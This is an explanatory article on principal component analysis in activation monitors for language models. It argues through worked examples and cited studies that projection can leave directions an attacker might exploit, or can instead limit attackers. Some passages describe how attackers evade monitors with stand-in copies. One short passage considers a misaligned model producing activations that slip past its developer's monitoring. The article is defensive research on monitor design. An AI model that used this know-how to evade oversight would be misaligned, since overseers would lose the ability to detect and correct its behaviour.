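# Dimensionality reduction as an attack surface in monitors of model activations

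## How activation monitors work and where dimensionality reduction enters

An activation monitor reads the numbers a neural network computes internally, rather than the text it produces, and scores how suspicious those numbers are. AI developers use these monitors to catch people misusing a language model and to catch the model itself misbehaving. Some monitors compress the numbers before scoring them, often with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that keeps the few directions along which typical data vary most and discards the rest. Compression reduces the computation a monitor needs and can make it more stable. It also leaves the monitor with no information about the discarded directions, and how much an attacker can exploit this is disputed.

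### Activations and the reasons for monitoring them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) studied three small open models whose activations have 2,048, 2,560 and 3,072 dimensions.

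These vectors carry rich information about what the model is computing, but people cannot interpret the raw numbers, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their tool translates activations into English. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its text did not mention this, so a monitor that reads only text would have had no evidence of it.

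Activation monitors are also cheap to run. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar size can double the cost of running the first, whereas an activation monitor adds only a small calculation on activations the model has already produced. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report activation monitors that roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put monitors of this kind into Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which an activation monitor screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a more expensive check. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation monitors as "Layer 0" of the company's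 internal monitoring, beneath a reviewing model and an investigating agent. Experts still understand the limits of many monitoring techniques poorly, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Probes and anomaly detectors

Activation monitors come in two main kinds, which differ in the data they need. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to recognise some property, such as "this request is harmful". In its linear form it multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a learned weight, adds the products to a constant b, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

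score = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the list of weights and σ is the squeezing function. Training picks w and b so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The operator then sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers a refusal or a closer look. A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the simplest probes average the activations.

Researchers first used probes to find out what a network encodes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, that tested whether a probe could predict properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations. A safety probe is the same tool trained to predict a different label. Its weak point is the labelled training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

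Designers fit an anomaly detector only to normal activations, so they need no examples of the bad behaviour. The detector scores new activations by how far they depart from the normal ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested this approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with the correct-answer names, then used them to rank hard questions with names from either set.

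In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) builds a detector from only 200 safe prompts. The method finds the single direction along which these prompts' activations vary most, measures the angle between that direction and each new activation, and scores the activation by how improbable its angle would be for a safe prompt. Such detectors don't require anyone to foresee the attack, but they measure only how unusual an activation is, not whether the prompt is harmful.

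Outside language models, the same task is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs unlike the data the detector was fitted on. Much of the evidence on PCA and detection comes from that field, particularly from image classifiers, so it matters which kind of network each result concerns.

Studies usually evaluate both kinds of monitor by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Llorente-Saguer reports AUROCs between 93.7% and 96.4% for telling harmful prompts from safe ones, across six variants of two language models with under a billion parameters each. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor in use has to run at one, normally one with very few false alarms.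 A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at that threshold, so some studies report the share of attacks that get through at a fixed false-positive rate, often 1%.

### Principal component analysis step by step

PCA dates back to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933, long before the networks in question. According to Barez and colleagues, Elman applied it to activations in 1991, using it to trace how the hidden states of a small recurrent network moved as the network processed a sentence word by word.

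The procedure starts with a sample of n activations, each with d coordinates, usually taken from normal inputs. The analyst subtracts the sample mean from each activation. From here on, h stands for an activation with this mean subtracted.

The next step is to compute the covariance matrix C, a d-by-d table of how the coordinates vary together. The entry in row a and column b is the sample average of coordinate a times coordinate b. In matrix notation, C is the average of hh', where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row.

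The analyst then finds the eigenvectors of C. These are the directions uᵢ that the matrix stretches without turning:

C uᵢ = λᵢ uᵢ

A d × d covariance matrix has d eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d, which can be chosen to have length one and be at right angles to one another. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the data along uᵢ. The principal components are these eigenvectors, sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

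Finally the analyst keeps the top k and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The coordinate of an activation along a component is yᵢ = uᵢ'h, and the k numbers y₁ to yₖ together make up U'h. This short list is all that a monitor working after PCA receives. Any activation now splits into two parts:

h = UU'h + (h − UU'h)

The term UU'h lies in the retained subspace, the span of the top k components. The bracketed term lies in the discarded subspace, which contains every direction perpendicular to the retained subspace. Because the two terms are perpendicular, the squared length of h is the sum of their squared lengths, by the Pythagorean theorem.

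Explained variance is the share of the total variance that the retained directions carry:

explained variance = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all d eigenvalues)

Designers often choose the number of components, k, to keep a set share of the variance. The probe for false statements in *Detection Without Correction* (2026) keeps 95%, which takes between 97 and 184 components depending on the model and the portion of the data. Other designers fix k directly. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) sets it to 100.

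The percentage of variance that the top components carry depends heavily on the sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the top component carried 96.66% of the variance when the sample included every token, but 3.89% when it left out the first position of each sequence. A designer who wanted to retain 95% of the variance would keep one direction with the first sample and at least 25 with the second, for the same network at the same layer. The effect varies by model. In Pythia-160M, an open research model, the same exclusion only lowered the share from 92.41% to 88.16%.

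PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, without using labels or information about later layers. It could therefore give a low rank to a direction that has little variance on normal inputs but that the network's later computation depends on.

### Three scores and the directions they read

Most of the detectors in this debate use one of three scores, or a close relative.

| Score | Formula | Directions it reads |
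|---|---|---|
| Retained-only score | any function of U'h | the top k |
| Residual score | length of h − UU'h | the other d − k, all weighted alike |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + …, over all d directions | all d, each relative to its own variance |

A retained-only score is any score whose sole input is U'h, such as a probe or a distance to known examples. If v is any vector in the discarded subspace, then U'v = 0, so U'(h + v) = U'h and the score does not change, however long v is. People disagree about whether an attacker can produce such a v and whether it would change what the network does.

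A linear probe has blind spots even without PCA. It measures the full activation h along a single direction, w, so its score stays the same when h moves at right angles to w. Putting PCA in front of the probe restricts w to the retained subspace, so the relevant comparison is between a probe with that restriction and one without it. The probes that Cunningham and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues describe take the full activation as input, so the concern about PCA does not apply to them directly.

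The residual score, the complement of a retained-only score, measures how much of the activation PCA fails to reproduce. Changes inside the retained subspace do not affect it.

The Mahalanobis distance includes all components, both retained and discarded. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) write it as the sum in the table to show its link with PCA. Each term is the squared number of standard deviations the activation lies from the mean along one component, and each term averages 1 over the fitting data. They also define partial versions that sum over only some of the components. A version that sums over only the top k is a retained-only score, even if it is called a Mahalanobis distance.

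The scores can differ widely for the same input. As a made-up example, suppose an activation has three coordinates, with variances 100, 25 and 0.01 along the principal components, and a monitor keeps the top two, which explain 99.99% of the variance. An input with coordinates 10, 5 and 1 is one standard deviation from the mean along each retained component, so its distance computed from those two components alone is ordinary. But its residual is 1, compared with about 0.1 for normal inputs, and its full squared Mahalanobis distance is 1 + 1 + 100 = 102, compared with an average of 3.

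Here the residual score and the Mahalanobis distance both detect the departure, but they can disagree. If we add a fourth direction with variance 4 and discard it too, normal residuals are around 2. A departure of 1 along the third direction is then too small to stand out in the residual score, but it still adds 100 to the Mahalanobis sum. With thousands of discarded directions of very unequal variance, the choice of score can determine whether a detector works. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that in an image classifier, the low-variance directions carried much of the useful signal.

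### Why designers reduce dimensions anyway

The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction, so it needs an estimate of the variance λᵢ along each one. These variances are hard to estimate from a small sample, because n activations, once centred, span at most n − 1 dimensions. Llorente-Saguer used 200 safe prompts and a model whose activations have 1,024 coordinates, which leaves at least 825 directions where the measured variance is exactly zero and the Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero. Johnston and colleagues also had too little data for the number of dimensions, and for one of their scores they first projected the activations onto the directions with nonzero variance. They also tried a Mahalanobis distance along the top components alone.

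More data helps only gradually. An estimation error of 0.01 is harmless in a variance of 100, but in a variance of 0.01 it halves the term if the estimate is 0.02 and makes it infinite if the estimate is zero. The smallest eigenvalues therefore have the largest influence on the score and the least reliable estimates. Dropping them loses information but makes the score more stable, which can be worthwhile with a few hundred samples.

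The other motives for dimensionality reduction are "to reduce noise and accelerate inference", which is why Azov and colleagues include optional PCA in SALLIE, a current detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (inputs that get a model to drop its safety rules or its instructions). SALLIE compares each new activation, at many layers, with stored examples from a training set of roughly 65,000, so shorter vectors reduce the computation needed.

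Dimensionality reduction often seems not to hurt a monitor's performance. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, probes on 100 components performed almost identically to probes on the full activations. But such a comparison shows only that the discarded directions were unnecessary for telling apart the texts in the test set. It does not show how well the monitor would handle inputs that somebody wrote with it in mind.

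### The adversary

An attack on a monitored model succeeds only if the model does what its operator wants to prevent and the monitor's score stays below the threshold. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) measure this with the evasion rate, which is the share of harmful responses that go unflagged at a fixed false-positive rate.

The attacker normally controls only the input. The network computes the activations, so the attacker can reach only those that some input produces, and the vector v from the argument above may not be among them. With an image classifier, the attacker can change each pixel slightly and so control the activations fairly precisely. Precise control is harder with text, where the attacker can only swap whole tokens. Some experiments let the attacker edit activations directly, so their results give an upper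 bound on what an attacker with the same knowledge could do through the input.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Aremu and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker consults some version of the monitor while building it and uses the output to choose or improve the attack. A non-adaptive attacker may still try hundreds of prompts and learn from the model's refusals, but doesn't take the monitor into account. An adaptive attacker might be able to query the real monitor, or might have a full copy of the network and the monitor and calculate which changes lower the monitor's score. Aremu and colleagues study an attacker who cannot query the deployed monitor and builds a local substitute.

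An attacker can often evade a monitor by developing attacks against a stand-in for it. If the monitor is public and contains no randomness, the attacker can copy it exactly, so any input that evades the copy also evades the original. In one set of experiments, attacks built this way evaded each of the three existing monitors tested (one activation probe and two text classifiers) at least 79% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. PCA adds little secrecy, since anyone with the model's weights and a similar sample of normal text can compute roughly the same top components. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements to Gemini's probes did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

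The adversary can also be the model itself, which is OpenAI's concern in its internal monitoring. A misaligned model produces the activations itself, so it would not need to search for an adversarial input. Most of the experiments on PCA concern outside attackers and apply only loosely to this case.

There are three competing views on how PCA affects an attacker's ability to evade a monitor. One is that projection removes information the monitor needs, because an attacker who moves the activation only within the discarded subspace can change the network's behaviour without changing the score. Another is that projection limits the attacker, because it removes the many low-variance directions in which small changes to the input could otherwise lower the score. A third is that the number of dimensions matters little, because an attacker who optimises against the detector itself will evade it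 whether it uses ten directions or all of them.

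## The view that projection hides what an attacker does

The worry about PCA rests on a short piece of algebra from the previous section. A retained-only score has the form s(h) = g(U'h), where g can be any function, so adding a vector v from the discarded subspace does not change it:

s(h + v) = g(U'h + U'v) = g(U'h) = s(h)

The model's later layers receive all of h + v, so the model's behaviour may change while the monitor's score does not.

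### Why a better classifier does not help

The algebra holds for every g, so collecting more labelled examples or training a larger classifier does not help against such an attack. An attack and a harmless input with the same retained coordinates get the same score, so any threshold flags both or neither. On a test set of only such pairs, the AUROC is exactly 50%.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) describes a monitor of this form for image classifiers. The monitor projects each layer's activations with PCA and then classifies them by their nearest neighbours. Its designers chose nearest neighbours partly because the method has no gradient, so an attacker cannot calculate which small changes would lower the score. This protects only g, because an attacker who stays in the discarded subspace already knows that the score will not change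 and needs only the gradient of the image classifier.

A linear probe on the full activation also has blind spots, but its operator can retrain it on newly discovered attacks to adjust its weights to detect them, or add a second probe with different weights to cover some of what the first one misses. Neither remedy works for directions that PCA removes before the probes run. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the monitor keeps 100, no probe receives the other 3,996 until someone refits the PCA.

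### A worked example with three directions

The previous section's example had three directions, with variances 100, 25 and 0.01. Suppose the model computes an output that matters, such as its tendency to comply with a request, as a weighted sum of the three coordinates, with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The monitor again keeps the two directions with the highest variance.

| Direction | Standard deviation | Model's weight | Shift that moves the output by 5 | The same shift in standard deviations | Monitor reads it |
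|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 10 | no |

On normal inputs, the output has a variance of 0.1² × 100 + 0.1² × 25 + 5² × 0.01 = 1.5, so its standard deviation is about 1.2. A shift of 1 along the third direction moves the output by 5, about four times its standard deviation. The shift is also ten times the standard deviation of the normal data along that direction, far outside anything in that data, but the monitor's score does not change.

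An attacker confined to the retained directions would find it much harder to avoid detection. Suppose the monitor's score is the squared Mahalanobis distance over the top two components, which averages 2 on normal inputs. Starting from the mean, the lowest-scoring shift that moves the output by 5 is 40 along the first direction and 10 along the second, which raises the score to 16 + 4 = 20. If the normal data follow a bell curve, the threshold for 1% false alarms is about 9.2, so the monitor flags this shift. A Mahalanobis distance over all three directions would also detect the shift along the third, which scores 100 against a threshold of about 11.3. The lowest score for any combination of the three directions that moves the output by 5 is 16.7, which is still above that threshold.

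The weight of 5 is invented, but there is a reason to expect large weights on low-variance directions. A direction's influence on normal outputs is its weight times its standard deviation, so the third direction would need a weight of 10 to have as much influence as the first. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) makes this argument for linear classifiers and finds that many components with very low variance do get large weights. More generally, *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, and PCA measures only the variance. In the example, the third direction carries 0.008% of the activations' variance and a sixth of the output's variance.

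The argument doesn't depend on the model being unusually sensitive to the third direction, which the projection discards. Suppose all three weights were 0.1. The attacker would then need a shift of 50 along that direction, or 500 standard deviations, and the monitor's score would still not change, because the projection removes shifts of any size along it. This doesn't establish whether any input could produce such a shift.

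### Why PCA drops rare behaviour

PCA ranks directions by variance over the whole sample, so a feature that rarely appears gets a low rank even if it is large when it does appear. Suppose that a feature adds a to the activation along some direction in a fraction p of inputs, and adds nothing in the rest. Its average contribution is pa, and its variance is

p(1 − p)a²

With a = 10 and p = 0.001, the variance is about 0.1. A feature of size 1 that appears in half of all inputs has a variance of 0.25, so PCA ranks it higher. If the monitor keeps only directions with a variance of at least 1, a feature of size 10 must appear in at least about one input in a hundred to be kept, and a feature that appears in one input in a thousand must have a size of at least about 32.

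Small samples make this worse. A feature that occurs in one input in a thousand has an 82% chance of never appearing in a sample of 200, in which case it contributes nothing to the covariance matrix. Designers usually fit PCA to normal inputs only, which sets p to zero for any feature that occurs only in attacks.

Setting a high target for explained variance gives little protection, because a single component can meet it. In Pythia-160M, the top component explains at least 90% of the variance at every layer from 3 to 7, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In copies of the network with random weights, the top component explains only 4% to 5%, so the concentration comes from training.

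The formula assumes that nothing else varies along the feature's direction. If common features overlap with that direction, PCA may retain part of it. Even a random direction usually lies partly inside the retained subspace. With 100 components out of 4,096 dimensions, about 16% of its length falls there, so a feature of size 10 would leave a trace of about 1.6. That trace could easily go unnoticed if normal variation along the retained directions is much larger.

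Biologists have run into the same problem. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells and usually apply PCA before looking for rare cell types. In *A New Framework for Explainable Rare Cell Identification in Single-Cell Transcriptomics Data*, Su, Ting and colleagues (2026) ran one anomaly detector on four datasets, once on the gene measurements and once on PCA coordinates. Finding all of the top 5% of anomalies from the gene-based ranking would mean going through between 51% and 94% of the PCA-based ranking. Finding the PCA-based top 5% in the gene-based ranking would mean going through between 19% and 67%. This fits the calculation, but the comparison relies on the detector's own rankings, not a list of cells known to be rare. One dataset did contain a known minority, 16 cells out of 1,556, and the gene-based detector ranked them between 74th and 141st, so it didn't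 use the information well even though removing PCA had kept it.

Analysts of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, make a similar allowance. *Hyperspectral Image Denoising and Anomaly Detection Based on Low-rank and Sparse Representations* (2021) models most pixels with a low-dimensional subspace and adds a separate term for rare pixels, which the subspace represents badly.

### Discarded by the monitor, ignored by the model

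Some discarded directions are harmless because the model doesn't use them either. The null space of a single weight matrix W is the set of vectors z for which Wz = 0. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that W(x + cz) = Wx for every number c, so adding any multiple of z leaves the output unchanged. They illustrate this with a heavily noised picture for which their image network gives the same output as for the original. The monitor's projection ignores discarded directions for the same reason. If v lies in both the discarded subspace and the model's null space, adding it changes neither the monitor's score nor the model's behaviour.

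The directions PCA discards need not match the null space, because PCA gets its directions from the data and the null space depends on the weights. In *ViM* (2022), Wang, Li and colleagues compute a separate outlier score from each for image classifiers, using the null space of the final layer and the directions outside the top principal components. An image classifier's final layer must have a null space if it has more inputs than classes. A language model's final matrix has more outputs than inputs. In GPT-2, it turns 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens, so the dimensions alone do not guarantee a null space.

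In a whole network, which has many nonlinear layers, the null space also depends on the input. A change in a given direction may have no effect on the output for one input but alter it for another, and a large change may matter even where a small one in the same direction does not.

The two spaces can be compared exactly along the vector whose entries are all 1. Many language models apply LayerNorm, a rescaling step, to the activation before each part of the network uses it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that LayerNorm first removes the activation's component along this vector. In six of the seven models measured, activations were already nearly at right angles to the vector, so a monitor that keeps few components would probably discard it. In models with LayerNorm, discarding it loses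 no information that later layers could use, because LayerNorm removes the same component. Llama models use RMSNorm, which rescales the activation without removing the component. Their activations have even less of it, but their later layers can still use it, so a monitor that discards it may miss a direction an attacker could use.

Looking at one matrix in isolation can also mislead. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small that have almost no effect through the final matrix. Certain neurons write almost exclusively to these directions and still change the output. They make the activation longer, so LayerNorm divides the whole activation by a larger number and the model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top prediction. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025)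 confirms the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium. Removing three such neurons from the original model lowered the entropy of its output, a measure of uncertainty, by over 3%. In versions fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, removing them barely changed prediction error.

A long enough v in the discarded subspace will also shrink everything else in the activation when the next layer rescales it, even if the weights after that map v to zero. The exception is a v that the rescaling step removes first, such as the all-ones vector under LayerNorm.

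Low variance is easier to compute than the null space, so researchers sometimes use it as a substitute. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) study steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. They prove that, for small changes, adding a null-space vector to a steering vector does not change its effect. To estimate the size of the null space in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they collected activations on 200 prompts and counted between 57 and 139 directions with appreciable variation, depending on the model and layer. With one activation per prompt, that count could not exceed 199, regardless of how the model uses the thousands of other directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the low-variance directions are the null space.

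The paper's own measurements suggest that the directions outside the few dozen it counted are not a true null space. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions lies almost entirely outside those few dozen. Yet adding a random vector, equal in length to the steering vector and at right angles to it, moved Llama's output scores 54% to 84% as far as the steering vector did, and Qwen's 85% to 105%. A true null-space direction would not move them at all. Text classifiers detected little change in traits such as politeness, so a random push alters the output without steering it anywhere in particular, and an attacker would have to find the directions that do steer it.

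### Three conditions for a real vulnerability

The invariance of the score, the variance formula for rare features and the distinction between the two subspaces are mathematical results that hold for any network. They show that an attack could leave the score unchanged, but not how likely that is. Similarly, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) proves that two changes to an activation can have the same length and the same component along a reference direction, yet push a linear output opposite ways. It presents this as a mathematical possibility and leaves open whether a particular model uses the directions in which the two changes differ. A PCA monitor is vulnerable in practice only if three conditions hold, and each has to be tested empirically for a particular model and its deployment.

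1. The model responds to the discarded directions.
2. The adversary can reach those directions through inputs.
3. No other check reads them.

Evidence suggests that language models depend on low-variance directions as a group. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, disrupted these directions in ten models and found large changes in the predicted next token. But an attacker needs a useful response, such as compliance with a harmful request, and general damage to the model's predictions would not produce one.

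An attacker can reach the directions that projection discards more easily with images than with text. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that adversarial and clean images looked alike along the top ten components of an image classifier's activations, and infers that the two differed along low-variance components. With text, the attacker can only choose from a discrete set of prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) use this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* to prove that, with probability one, no prompt exactly reproduces the activations that steering creates. In their tests on three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

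The same reasoning suggests that an attacker will almost never find a prompt that changes the activation by a vector v for which U'v is exactly zero. The attacker doesn't need one, because the monitor passes any input whose retained coordinates are close enough to normal. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, so their theorem does not settle whether an attacker can find one.

Their experiments do show how much the effects of direct editing and prompting can differ. Forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answer with the word "Here" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.8% to 92.8%. On a version of the model adversarially trained on its internal activations, forcing the same word succeeded 0% of the time, while steering still succeeded 91% of the time. An experiment that directly pushes activations into the discarded subspace can therefore show that the model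 responds, but not that a user could cause the same change in activations.

The remaining condition depends on the rest of the system. If v changes the model's behaviour, it must also change activations at later layers, because the model computes its output from them. Those changes may fall within the subspace that a later monitor retains. The 2018 nearest-neighbour detector has a separate PCA for each layer, so an attacker would have to avoid the retained directions at all of them. A classifier applied to the model's answer could also catch an attack that the activation monitor missed. But if a PCA-based monitor did the first screening in a system like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe, an attack that left the monitor's score unchanged would never reach the second check.

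## The view that projection limits the attacker

Some designers of image classifiers use PCA because it makes the classifier ignore most directions. If a classifier computes its answer from U'x alone, where x is the image, no change within the discarded subspace can alter that answer. An attacker has to change the retained coordinates, which vary so much across normal images that a small change rarely affects the answer. By the same argument, projection in a monitor leaves an attacker fewer ways to lower the score of a suspicious activation.

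### Why small-variance directions weaken a classifier

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, the 2017 paper that found large weights on many low-variance components, was the first to test PCA as a defence of this kind. Its argument concerns the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. A linear classifier switches its answer where w·x + b = 0. The shortest change that reaches this boundary runs parallel to w, and its length is

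|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A large weight on a low-variance component adds a lot to ‖w‖ but little to the typical size of w·x, so it brings the boundary closer.

Suppose a classifier uses a wide component with standard deviation 10 and weight 1, and a narrow component with standard deviation 0.1 and weight 10. The narrow component accounts for about 1% of the variance of the classifier's score but nearly all of ‖w‖, which is about 10. An input with a score of 10 is therefore about 1 unit from the boundary. Removing the narrow component changes the score by about 1 but reduces ‖w‖ to 1, so the distance grows to roughly 10.

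PCA forces the narrow component's weight to zero. A linear classifier could reach the same result by learning a weight of zero, but ordinary training doesn't lead to this because it rewards accuracy on normal data, and the narrow component helps slightly with that.

The paper reports that attacks needed up to 5 times as much modification after projection, while accuracy on unaltered inputs fell by 0.5 to 2% in most cases. The gains were largest for a linear classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With no defence, changes of length 0.5 caused errors on 99% of the images. Projecting onto 80 components reduced this to 20%, even when the attacker knew the projection and used the best possible attack, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.5% to 90.6%. An attacker who didn't know about the projection succeeded on only 2%, so some of the protection in that setting came from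 secrecy.

Projection helped neural networks less. For a small network on the same digits, keeping 40 components meant that an attack needed a modification 1.5 to 2.2 times as large, depending on the attack. For a convolutional network, then the standard type for images, the improvement was marginal. But many activation monitors are linear probes, so the argument about weights applies more directly to them than to the networks they monitor.

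The same paper tests a softer alternative called anti-whitening, which multiplies each coordinate by a power of its variance instead of deleting low-variance components. A classifier then needs an even larger weight to use a narrow component, and training discourages large weights. On the small network, changes of length 1.5 succeeded on 72% of images with no defence, 39% with 40 components and 34% with anti-whitening. Accuracy was 97.5%, 96.7% and 97.3% respectively. The advantage for a monitor is that anti-whitening removes no direction completely, so a large enough shift along a narrow component can still affect the score.

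### A guarantee that extends along the discarded directions

Those experiments tested particular attacks, and a better attack might have done more damage. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) instead prove that no attack within a certain region can change an image classifier's answer.

Their proof builds on randomized smoothing, a method that adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the classifier's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for every change of length up to

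R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, p_B is the share that get the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the shares are 90% and 10%, R is about 1.28σ. In practice the shares are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Smoothing works poorly in high dimensions. According to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. The paper proposes splitting an image into two smaller ones with m and n pixels, where m + n = d, and smoothing each separately. The limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n, which for an even split is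 about 2.8 times 1/√d. The two smaller images together have as many pixels as the original, so smoothing in fewer dimensions can help even when no pixels are discarded.

Pfrommer and colleagues do discard dimensions. Their system projects the image onto its top principal components, adds noise to those coordinates, turns the result back into an image and classifies it. Suppose the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change of length up to R in the retained coordinates. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the new coordinates are

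U'(x + δ) = U'x + U'δ

so they have moved by U'δ. The answer therefore stays the same for every δ that satisfies

‖U'δ‖ ≤ R

This condition limits only the part of δ in the retained subspace, so the part in the discarded subspace can have any length. If the system keeps two of three dimensions, the safe region is an infinitely long solid cylinder of radius R. With more dimensions, it is a ball in the retained subspace extended infinitely along every discarded direction.

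An endless region has infinite volume, so the paper measures only the part inside the cube of possible images, whose sides have length 1. It compares the projected classifier with ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Method | Accuracy | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ |
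| CIFAR-10 | Projection, 450 components | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ |
| SVHN | Ordinary smoothing | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| SVHN | Projection, 150 components | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |

These volumes are tiny because the images have 3,072 dimensions, and in that space even a ball of radius 1 has a volume of only about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵. The median for ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a ball of radius about 0.5. Projection multiplies the volume by 10¹²⁰², equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 per dimension. The figures for projection are lower bounds, so the true gain may be larger.

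The source of the gain matters more for monitors than its size. Pfrommer and colleagues found that the certified radius in the retained coordinates was similar to the radius that ordinary smoothing certifies for the whole image, so almost all the extra volume comes from the discarded directions, which a PCA monitor doesn't read. Their rule of thumb is to keep enough components to explain 95% to 99% of the variance, which is close to what designers of monitors use. They also show that an attacker can fool an unprotected classifier through low-variance directions alone, so the protection addresses a real weakness.

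### Room for more noise

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues had already used projection to improve smoothing, by a different argument, in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020). The certified radius is proportional to the amount of noise, but too much noise obscures the image. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n dimensions has a length of about σ√n, so if the image has length √n, σ cannot be much more than a small constant.

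Suppose the image lies almost entirely in a subspace with r dimensions. Noise confined to that subspace has a length of only about σ√r, so σ can be about √(n/r) times larger before the noise reaches the same length. For CIFAR-10, the paper keeps 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel, which gives a factor of about 2.3. The best results came at around half that factor, with noise only about 13% greater than in the competing method.

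Even so, projection improved the trade-off between certified robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. With at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images certified against changes of length 1, the earlier method's accuracy on unaltered images was about 50%, while the projected one's was about 65%. The earlier method did better against very small changes, because PCA loses a little accuracy that the extra noise tolerance doesn't make up for.

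### Fewer dimensions do not guarantee robustness

These calculations all measure a change by its ordinary length. Attacks on images are often limited instead by how much each pixel may change. The effect of projection then depends on which subspace is chosen, as well as on its dimension. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) measure how far such a change can move the projected point. If each of n pixels can change by up to ε, the point can move by up to εκ, where κ depends on the subspace and can be as large as √n.

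Even a projection onto a single dimension can reach this maximum. Adding ε to every pixel moves the projected point by ε√n, the full length of the change, if the retained direction weights all pixels equally, but by only ε if that direction is a single pixel. For CIFAR-10 images, after a standard change of coordinates, the paper found 200-dimensional subspaces that captured over 99% of the signal and had κ between 19 and 21, compared with a maximum of 32. Ordinary PCA doesn't search for such subspaces because it considers only variance.

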